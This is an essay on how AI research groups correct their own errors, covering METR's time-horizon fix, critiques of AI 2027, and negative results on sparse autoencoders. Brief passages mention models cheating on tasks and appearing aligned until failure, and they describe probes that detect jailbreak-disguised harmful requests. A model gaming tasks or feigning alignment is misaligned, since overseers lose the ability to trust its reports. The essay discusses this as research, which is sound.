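METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and its best-known product is a graph of "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon measures capability rather than alignment, so a model with a long horizon can do difficult work but may not do what people intend.

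METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit the results. But *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that until 3 March 2026, METR's code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it made every curve slightly too flat.

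As an invented example, suppose a strong model succeeds at 70% of four-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 9.3 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve so that β is 0.8, it reaches 50% at 11.5 hours, and removing the penalty cuts the 50% horizon by 19%. The flatter curve also lowers the 80% horizon, from 2.3 hours to 2.0. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so a flatter curve makes the 50% horizon too short.

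METR's correction had the same pattern. It cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

### How METR announced the correction

METR reported correcting a regularization mistake that affected its measurements in a one-line entry for 3 March in the change log on its time-horizon page. The entry doesn't include the size or direction of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists the correction among its recent publications. The full explanation came 17 days after the fix, in a note that METR credits to Alexander Barry. The note includes a chart comparing every model's old and corrected horizons.

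The time-horizon page shows the current estimates, but a visitor has to read the log to learn that they changed and Barry's note to learn by how much.

Barry wrote that finding one clear mistake raises the concern that there are others, so he tested further choices in the analysis. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose corrected horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes was the longest measured at the time.

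| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min, but very uncertain |

In the second row, better results on short tasks oddly produce a shorter horizon, again because of the slope. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve flattens to account for those failures and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

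Two of these choices would have lowered the estimate by more than the mistake had raised it. METR could have corrected the code without mentioning these choices, since none was a clear error. Barry also thought the choice of tasks mattered more than anything in his table. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was already 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR employee.

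That post is itself a much larger revision. In January, its author had forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks she thought it would be over 100 hours. Because the forecast was hers and not METR's, she could revise it on a blog without her colleagues having to agree on a number.

### Why METR had good reason to correct it

METR reuses its method whenever it tests a new model, so if it had left the penalty in place, it would have kept publishing wrong numbers. The distortion was greatest for the strongest models, which attract the most interest. An author can leave one doubtful paper alone and hope that people forget it, but METR's repeated errors would have made a later exposure more damaging.

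Outsiders were also fairly likely to expose an error, because METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outsider refitted the data with a model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR researchers replied in the comments that the post had misdescribed their method. They added that a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not shorter. The outsider conceded the point about the method and updated the post with more data.

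The statistician then volunteered a criticism that outsiders had mostly missed. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR had estimated the rest. This was already public in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but someone trying to protect METR's reputation would be unlikely to have drawn attention to it.

Other critics were less friendly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* accuses METR of relying on a small, biased sample of its peers and of not being open enough about it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ in ability. With critics like these, METR could expect someone to find a penalty in its public code, though its note doesn't say who did.

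Admitting the mistake also did METR little harm. In its January estimates, time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a 20% cut equals four to six weeks of progress, so the correction barely affected the conclusion that most readers took from the graph. METR had also prepared readers for the correction, because one of the method's main authors had warned in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

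The case is good evidence that a measurement organization will fix a small error within its own method, but weaker evidence of what METR would do about an error that made the whole trend disappear.

### Larger revisions with no mistake to admit

METR had changed some of its numbers much more in January, when it released a new version of the task suite. The estimate for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Among other changes, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors.

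Releasing regular versions makes it easy for an organization to repair bad tasks, because it can present the repair as an improvement. METR published its old and new estimates side by side, which many organizations would not do. But readers still can't tell how much of the 55% change in GPT-5's estimate came from repairing bad tasks and how much came from adding new ones. A separate notice about a mistake is more embarrassing for the organization but gives readers more information.

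METR has also admitted, in a progress report, that its randomized trial method has become unreliable. Its first trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. In a follow-up, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR says the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

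A measurement organization can even benefit from admitting that its old method has stopped working, because this makes a case for paying someone to build a new one. METR was hiring heavily at the time. An organization has less to gain from admitting that its new method is no better than the old one.

### AI Futures and a critic

A small research nonprofit has more to lose, because it may be known for only one or two pieces of work. The AI Futures Project is known mainly for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. A statistical model of when AI would reach "superhuman coder" level supported the scenario. An error in that model therefore threatened the group's best-known claim, which also mattered for policy because it implied that governments would have much less time to prepare.

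In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a very long critique of the model. One objection concerned a curve in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond, so the choice of curve largely determined the forecast. The curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, but titotal found the arguments for choosing it weak.

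AI Futures Project first replied in a comment, saying that titotal's critique did not significantly change the group's overall median forecast. It later edited the comment to say that such a change was plausible. It then published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group had paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes, and calculated that the main correction would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. In the LessWrong version of the response, it apologized for the delay but disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad.

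Nine months is a substantial change to a forecast about the next few years. But the group was conceding errors in a model it no longer needed to defend, because it was about to replace it with a new one, released at the end of December. The $500 may matter more for future corrections. It is a small sum for weeks of work, but it shows other critics that the group wants to hear about its errors, which makes errors in whatever it publishes next more likely to be exposed.

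### Grading a scenario

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

They could have reported only the more favorable result, from averaging over all 15 individual predictions, which gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less important than direct measures of AI's abilities, so they averaged over categories and got 58% to 66%. They published both results, along with a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction so that readers could check whether anything was missing.

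AI Futures Project also acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 because METR's trial on developers had not come out yet.

The grades for qualitative predictions depended much more on the graders' judgment. *AI 2027* had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not find especially heavy use of this kind, but they thought the prediction was correct in spirit. They marked themselves wrong on another prediction because the scenario had given the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and the actual lead was at most about two months.

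Forecasters have an incentive to revise their claims publicly that most alignment researchers lack. Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date passes, so staying silent doesn't hide a failure for long. The bet Alex Turner lost over steering vectors worked similarly. But a reader of the grading post pointed out that nobody can check the scenario's alignment claims this way, because a model may appear aligned until something goes wrong. An organization can therefore be very candid about its forecasts of AI progress without ever having its safety claims tested in the same way.

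### Companies that approve their own corrections

An AI company has strong reasons to find its own errors, because engineers who rely on a safety method need to know if it doesn't work. But the company can tell them privately. A public correction gives rivals the same information, and it may contradict something the company said at a launch or to a regulator.

An organization can withhold corrections more easily when its employees need permission to publish. A manager can stop a correction without disputing it, for instance by asking for more experiments until the authors move on to other work. Outsiders then see what they would have seen if there had been no error.

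Kokotajlo's career suggests that such limits can delay an employee's forecast, and if so, they can also delay a revision of one. Before joining OpenAI's policy team, he wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like* and promised a sequel. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI limited his ability to speculate publicly while he worked there, and the sequel didn't appear. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. This account comes from people who worked on *AI 2027* with him, and it concerns a forecast, not the correction of an alignment result. The sequel may also have been delayed simply because he was busy.

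Outsiders also struggle to catch a company's errors, because the evidence is often inside the company. When METR saw that Opus 4.6 did much worse without the public tasks, one possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained the model on them. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not. The answer is believable, because METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks responsible for most of the difference, and Opus 4.6 was good at similar problems elsewhere. But METR didn't have Anthropic's training data to examine, whereas anyone who doubts METR can download its code.

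A commercially owned lab can still be candid about its own research. Google DeepMind, for example, published disappointing results about its work on sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But those results concerned a research tool, and a company would probably find it harder to withdraw a claim about the safety of a product it was already selling.

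### Why counting corrections can mislead

Suppose one organization finds ten errors in its work, another finds 40, and each publishes eight corrections. They look equally candid to outsiders, although the first disclosed 80% of its known errors and the second 20%. A third organization that publishes no corrections may be hiding all its errors, or may have been careful enough to make no serious ones.

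The published corrections are also unlikely to be typical. Organizations have the most reason to suppress the corrections that would damage them most, so the ones they publish will tend to be minor, like a 20% reduction in a figure that doubles every few months. Someone who studied only published corrections would conclude that admitting an error does an organization little harm.

A list of claims fixed in advance avoids part of this problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo could choose how to average their 15 quantitative predictions, but they couldn't quietly drop the ones that had failed. METR has a looser commitment. It publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR judges its estimate good enough to stand behind, and it tells readers not to treat its list as complete.

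Former employees can reveal some of what organizations leave out, although people who leave after a dispute may have seen more problems than most, or may describe them less charitably. An anonymous survey of current employees at AI companies, like the one Rohrer and colleagues ran among scientists, would give a first estimate of how many doubtful claims remain uncorrected, if employees trusted that their answers were anonymous.

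## Does enthusiasm for a new research agenda delay negative results?

While a research agenda is new and exciting, an organization may have no known errors to hide because nobody has run the experiments that would expose them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good case for testing whether enthusiasm delays such experiments. They were among the most popular interpretability tools in 2024, and by spring 2025 some of the researchers who had developed them were reporting that much simpler methods worked better.

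### How enthusiasm could slow correction

Researchers introducing a method usually show it on examples where it works. Suppose a new method beats the standard one on 2.2% of tasks, roughly the rate found for one use of SAEs. If 60 groups each try it on one task and publish only if it wins, there is a 74% chance that at least one success appears. Readers then see one or two successes and none of the roughly 58 failures, even though nobody has published anything false.

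A new method also looks better when compared with a weak baseline. Improving a baseline takes effort, and people excited about the new method would rather spend that effort on it. If their readers share the excitement, nobody asks for a better comparison.

Newcomers soon have a stake in the method too. A student who has spent a year learning to train SAEs has a skill that is useful as long as other people want SAEs. That student is well placed to discover that something simpler does the same job, but publishing the discovery would make their own skill less useful.

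A failed experiment can also look like the experimenter's fault. When everyone else reports successes, a student who gets a null result will first suspect a bug. SAEs have many settings, so a skeptical reader can always suggest a larger SAE or better training data. Ruling out these explanations takes much longer than reporting a success. This raises T in the author's sum for negative results in particular.

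### What a sparse autoencoder does

Like steering vectors, SAEs work with the list of numbers, x, that makes up a language model's activity at one layer. Single numbers in this list are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction (a particular pattern across the whole list), and only a few concepts are active at once.

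An SAE is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It first converts x into a much longer list, z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z are called latents. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

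‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term penalizes bad reconstructions and the right term penalizes activity in z, so the SAE learns to rebuild x from few latents. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In one setup from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), x has 2,304 numbers and z has 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 are active at a time.

Researchers then look at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and give the latent a label, such as "DNA sequences" or "legal terminology". Often another language model does the labeling.

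Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. They mostly measured how well the SAE reconstructed x and how easily they could label its latents. An SAE can do well on both measures without being useful for anything.

### From the first successes to the end of 2024

In autumn 2023, a team at Anthropic and another research group showed that SAEs trained on small language models learned many latents that people could interpret. In 2024, researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

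Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update around spring 2024. Its two main goals at the time were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. The team was already candid. It reported, for instance, that a training technique from Anthropic had done worse than the older one in its tests. It also expected some of its own claims to be wrong, and asked readers to treat them like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But these negative results were mostly about how best to train and study SAEs. Few people were testing whether SAEs were better than simpler tools.

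Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list seven new or improved sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between April and December 2024 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but they knew of only two papers since 2023 reporting that SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. One found SAEs worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography, and the other found them less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model.

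Kantamneni and colleagues found "surprisingly few negative results", but they also found few successes on practical tasks, each from a study of a single example. Most researchers had apparently not tested their methods on practical tasks, so the shortage of negative results doesn't show that they were hiding failures.

### A positive result and its reversal

A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to find out what a model represents. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as sentences that are grammatical and sentences that aren't, and fit weights w and b so that

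p = σ(w · x + b)

is high for one group and low for the other. This is ordinary logistic regression on the model's activity, and researchers were using probes of this kind years before SAEs became popular. An SAE probe does the same with a few latents from z in place of x. If the latents are real concepts, an SAE probe should be harder to mislead when examples are scarce or badly labeled.

In late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested this idea on more than 60 datasets in a two-week sprint at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. They published the results on LessWrong as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, rising to 35% with fewer than 34 examples, and more often still when most of the noise was in the labels. Kantamneni and Engels acknowledged that baselines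 usually won and that SAEs had no advantage on unfamiliar data, but concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

The full paper followed in February 2025 and covered 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced groups, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For the first two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods, including logistic regression, does best on a validation set. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the practitioner's final results on average. Even with plentiful, clean data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and done slightly worse overall. In the other two conditions, where validation data would be misleading, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and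 again found no overall advantage.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the early successes disappeared. Some of the wins on noisy data had probably been luck, because the team couldn't tell in advance which method would win. When SAE probes combined information from a whole passage instead of using only its last token, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Then the team built a better baseline that could also use the whole passage, and the share fell to 8.7%.

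In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this result came from a single dataset, and that the ordinary probes combined information across the passage in a way that works poorly. They couldn't determine which of these explained the difference because they didn't have the dataset.

The pair had been most excited about using SAEs to find faults in datasets. One latent flagged ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labeled as correct. Neel Nanda, who had proposed the project, suggested trying the same thing with a plain probe, and to their surprise it worked as well.

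They retitled the old post and put a note at the top, with the old title preserved underneath. The note says that their results are now "substantially more negative" and that logistic regression worked just as well in the case studies. The second claim is slightly too harsh on SAEs, since the paper reports that the single latent was still considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences.

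The reversal took only a few months, although the two authors write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also had something to gain from reversing, since their positive post came out of a two-week sprint, while the negative paper appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2025.

### DeepMind tests its own method

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published their own test in spring 2025. They wanted a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, so they chose detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful. The probes had to recognize such requests even when the user disguised them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

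The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected the SAE probes to do well there because a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns from its training examples.

They found the opposite. Linear probes had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar data, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Probes using a single latent couldn't fit the training data, and probes using about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

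The team's reaction to this disappointment shows why negative results take a lot of work. They wondered whether the comparison was unfair because their SAEs had not been trained on a chat model's own responses, so they trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned old ones in several ways. This closed only about half the gap. If the SAEs had done better at the first attempt, the team would have had much less reason to spend time checking whether the comparison unfairly favored the SAEs.

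SAEs did help the team find one flaw in the data. The team noticed a latent that responded to question marks, and realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing this clue probably improved the linear probes too, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues couldn't say exactly why the SAE probes had performed worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs might have failed to learn the relevant ones. They said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other researchers had also reported failures in probing, unlearning and steering. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment", while keeping SAEs as a tool. They speculated that the field was somewhat overinvested in SAEs.

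The two sets of results are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. They had also helped design new SAEs in 2024, so their reporting of null results counts somewhat against the theory that investment in a method discourages people from disclosing its failures. Their experience may even have made the null results more convincing, since few readers would think they didn't know how to train an SAE.

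Publishing informally also helped. The team thought the material was a poor fit for a paper, and the post went out with "TODO" notes where links should have been. A LessWrong curator then promoted it, praising the negative results and the team's careful account of how much those results had changed its views.

One comment under the post supports the idea that enthusiasm distracts people from baselines. The commenter's group found in 2023 that linear probes classified very well, though they often relied on accidental patterns. The finding appeared only as a figure in a larger paper. The group did not compare probes with SAEs because SAEs were just emerging. The commenter thought in hindsight that the results should have received more attention.

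### Is the problem SAEs or interpretability?

The most substantial objection came from Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later answered Ngo's retrospective. In an exchange on X that he copied into the comments, Marks argued that the experiment didn't test what SAEs are supposed to do, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activity into concepts might lose to a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs.

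He concluded from this that when a method that involves no interpretation beats an SAE, the result weakens the case for interpretability as a whole. He counted linear probes among such methods, as long as researchers use them only to classify and don't study the directions they find. He thought the team had presented a limitation of interpretability as a limitation of SAEs, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

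Nanda replied that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them. He also thought the size of the gap counted against them, since he would have been content with a slightly worse result. In his view, either harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts or the SAEs had failed to find it.

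Marks accepted much of this evidence but still thought some of it should lower people's opinion of interpretability generally. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, mostly agreed. He said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability and had already moved away from much of that work.

In a later comment, Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a rough clustering tool and had not appreciated how many people saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. He agreed that those people probably did have to change their minds a lot.

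Readers of Subhash and Josh's report also objected that all the probes used the same layer of the model, where some properties might not be present as simple concepts. An ordinary probe could still detect such a property by combining many weak clues, but a probe restricted to a few latents could not. One reply was that although the results mattered little to someone who only wanted SAEs to discover unknown concepts, they did show that SAEs were less useful for practical tasks.

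Marks's objection is partly right, and it matters for judging how much the DeepMind team had revised its claims. An interpretability researcher has less to lose by blaming SAEs than by blaming interpretability, just as Redwood could keep adversarial training on its agenda by blaming the execution of its project. But Nanda's argument doesn't depend on that one experiment, and a method that loses most fair comparisons has a problem even if other interpretability methods would lose them too.

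### Later attacks and defenses

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data because there was no true list of concepts to check them against. They generated activity from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the matching number of latents and level of activity. The SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. But they recovered only about 9% of the true directions, according to the team's short summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on Hugging Face.

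The team also compared normal SAEs with deliberately restricted versions on a real language model. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. This version did about as well as a normal SAE on the standard tests. For editing a model's factual answers, it scored 0.73 and the normal SAE scored 0.72. The summary's conclusion was that SAEs were "barely better than random baselines".

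Korznikov and colleagues are more careful in the revised paper. They report that three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, but the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version of the test, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and another design recovered only three of 3,200. They now describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

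The comparison with random baselines also needs care, because "close to a random starting point" allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a lot of learning. When the team fixed the directions completely, the SAE accounted for only 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for a normal SAE.

Other researchers have defended SAEs or tried to repair them. AxBench, one of the negative studies on steering, was subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, mentions a reply whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Cui, Zhang and colleagues explain mathematically why standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true concepts, and they propose a reweighting meant to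 help. Smith and colleagues had themselves named a recent design, Matryoshka SAEs, as a hopeful sign. The negative results of 2025 didn't end the agenda, and some may turn out to be too pessimistic.

### How long was the delay?

| Date | Event | Months since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic's team publishes its first major SAE results | 0 |
| August 2024 | DeepMind releases Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that anyone can use | 10 |
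| September 2024 | One of the two early negative results appears | 11 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues publish their 113-dataset test | 16 |
| Spring 2025 | Smith and colleagues lower the priority of SAE research | 17 to 19 |
| February 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues publish their synthetic test | 28 |

About 16 months passed between the first excitement and a broad comparison with strong baselines. Enthusiasm can't explain the whole gap, because researchers needed time to build SAEs good enough for a fair test. Kantamneni and colleagues relied on the SAEs in Gemma Scope for their main results.

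If a comparable study takes four months, the avoidable delay was roughly between two months and a year. A study started when Gemma Scope came out could have finished in December 2024, two months before the actual paper, and one started in October 2023, with the small SAEs of the time, could have finished a year before it.

The argument for the lower figure is that a failure on small, early SAEs would have convinced few people, but successes on those same SAEs had persuaded many people to work on them. If the field had demanded equally strong evidence for positive and negative results, the higher figure would be closer to the truth.

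The rewards also changed as the agenda grew. In late 2023, a paper showing that SAEs made poor classifiers would have interested few people, because few people were using them. By 2025, the same finding affected the plans of many researchers. The reward for a negative result, G, therefore probably rises with the number of people who have invested in the method, so it is largest after much of the effort has already gone into it.

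The reward for a negative result can also become large enough to encourage exaggeration. A claim of "barely better than random" attracts more readers than a complaint about evaluation metrics, and Korznikov's team had to tone down its claim, as researchers with positive results do. Only months earlier, much the same team had claimed in a paper's title that its own SAE design could "uncover atomic features".

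### Who can afford to give up a method

The DeepMind team could be candid fairly comfortably. Its members' salaries didn't depend on SAEs, and they already had other projects in mind, such as studying how further training changes a model internally and interpreting models that reason at length. They could also present the change as good judgment about priorities. Turner's team had a similar advantage when steering vectors failed to beat prompting.

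A startup that sells SAE-based tools, or a nonprofit whose grant proposal promises better SAEs, would find the same admission much harder, because its funding depends on the method. A group that defines itself by its goal can drop SAEs without abandoning its purpose. In the exchange on X, Tom McGrath said he preferred to speak of "interpreter models" rather than SAEs because "we're attached to the end goal, not the details of methodology". Defining a group this way also makes its agenda harder to refute, though, since no experiment on a particular method can count against the goal.

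Job security can't be the whole explanation, because Kantamneni and Engels had much less of it than DeepMind's staff and reversed themselves just as openly. They had an experienced mentor who kept asking for stronger baselines and was willing to put his name on the negative paper. A student whose supervisor has built a laboratory around SAEs may get neither kind of support, and if that student drops the project, the null result is never published.

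## Would peer reviewers force negative results into print?

A student who drops a project after a null result has nothing to submit, so no peer reviewer ever sees the failure. This complicates the argument that alignment researchers correct themselves too little because so much of their work appears without review. The argument assumes that reviewers can demand baselines and caveats before a paper appears, make authors report what failed, and compel a correction afterwards. Reviewers can do the first, though they often don't. They can't make authors report an experiment that no reviewer has heard of, and their work on a paper is over by the time it has been published and needs correcting.

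### Baselines and caveats

An author can ignore a forum commenter who asks for a stronger baseline, but may not get published if they ignore a reviewer who asks for one. Kantamneni and Engels had a mentor who kept asking for better baselines in their work on SAEs, and a good reviewer can do the same for authors without such a mentor.

Reviewers don't use this power reliably. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, cites a finding that in another applied field of machine learning, 79% of the papers that claimed to beat standard methods used weak baselines for comparison. Reviewers had presumably approved most of them.

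*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers use gains in accuracy as a stand-in for a paper's worth because gains are easy to see, while the novelty, significance and relevance that conferences ask them to judge are hard to assess. Karl and colleagues admit that reviewers have rejected papers of theirs for lacking competitive results, but they also cite evidence that performance is a poor stand-in. In several machine learning contests, the winner's improvement was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Another team screened 2,212 studies of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, examined the 62 most promising, and found none that doctors could use.

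Karl and colleagues also distinguish between a new method that fails to beat existing ones and an established method that does worse than people expected. They think the second failure is easier to publish. This rewards researchers for finding a method's failures after publishing it rather than before. Researchers who discover before publication that their method is no better than the baseline have little to submit. If they publish the method, wait for others to adopt it and then show that it fails, they have a more interesting paper. Kantamneni and Engels followed this sequence in good faith, with a positive post and then a negative paper at ICML.

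According to *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), students can be reluctant to report negative results because they expect reviewers to reject any paper without a record score.

### A failed experiment that the journal removed

Reviewers sometimes keep negative results out of print. Christopher Chabris, one of the psychologists who disowned a finding in the project run by Rohrer and colleagues, said this happened with a 1992 paper he coauthored. It reported that chess masters recognized positions faster and more accurately when the board appeared briefly in the left visual field, which sends signals first to the right side of the brain. He and his coauthor had submitted two experiments, but the journal had them remove one because its main result had a p-value below .10 but not below .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

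For the experiment that stayed in the paper, Chabris and his coauthor had tried several rules for excluding outliers and chosen an uncommon one that gave the result they expected. The journal therefore removed a weak result that readers should have seen and published a stronger-looking one that depended on choices the reviewers presumably didn't know about.

One reviewer also asked for about ten more analyses of the same data. The authors refused, explaining to the editor that so many tests would make the p-values meaningless, and the editor agreed. If a researcher runs ten independent tests for effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the .05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reviewer trying to be thorough can therefore cause a false positive by asking for more analyses without asking the authors to report all of them.

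Chabris put the removed experiment in his PhD thesis. He later tried to repeat it, couldn't recruit enough chess masters, and left the data unpublished.

Another psychologist in the project, Rickard Carlsson, had claimed to measure stereotypes in a new way. His paper went through at least two rounds of review without disclosing a third test that overlapped heavily with the new measure and would have undermined the claim. After the second round, his team added a key analysis that tested a different hypothesis from the one in their first study.

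Both of these cases come from psychology, one is more than 30 years old, and journals may have improved since. But machine learning has a similar problem. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) suggests that authors who withhold negative results may be responding to editors who prefer positive ones. On a forum, nobody asks an author to cut a failed experiment, there is no page limit, and adding a paragraph on what didn't work takes a few minutes. Informal publishing is probably better than peer review at getting small failures like these reported.

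### The min-p paper

A recent conference paper shows what reviewers can miss even when the authors have made their data public. When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler picks one. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, which gives more varied text but eventually nonsense. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a sampler called min-p, which considers only tokens that satisfy

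P(token) ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token. With p_base at 0.1, the cutoff is 9% when the model gives its favorite token a probability of 90%, but only 2% when the favorite has 20%. The sampler is therefore strict when the model is confident and permissive when it isn't. A popular alternative, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a fixed total.

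The min-p paper took shape during a fellowship at Apart Research, an AI safety nonprofit, although min-p isn't an alignment method. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, with the 18th-highest review scores of all submissions. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then re-examined the original paper's evidence.

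| In the reviewed paper | What the critics found | In later versions |
|---|---|---|
| People rated min-p against one other sampler, top-p | They had also rated ordinary sampling, and a third of all scores were missing | The missing scores appear |
| Min-p "consistently" scored higher | In the setting the critics tested, one of 12 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests | The results section claims "advantages", but the conclusion still says "consistently outperforms" |
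| An AI judge gave min-p a win rate of 52.01% and top-p 50.07% | These were the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p | Top-p has its higher score, 50.43% |
| Over 54,000 GitHub software projects used min-p | The authors had searched for "min-p", which produces many false matches | The figure is gone |

The min-p paper claimed that projects using min-p had 1.1 million GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Reviewers could have questioned this claim without seeing any data, but three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees them, praised min-p's wide adoption. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of the leading language-model projects and got 453,000, less than half the claimed total.

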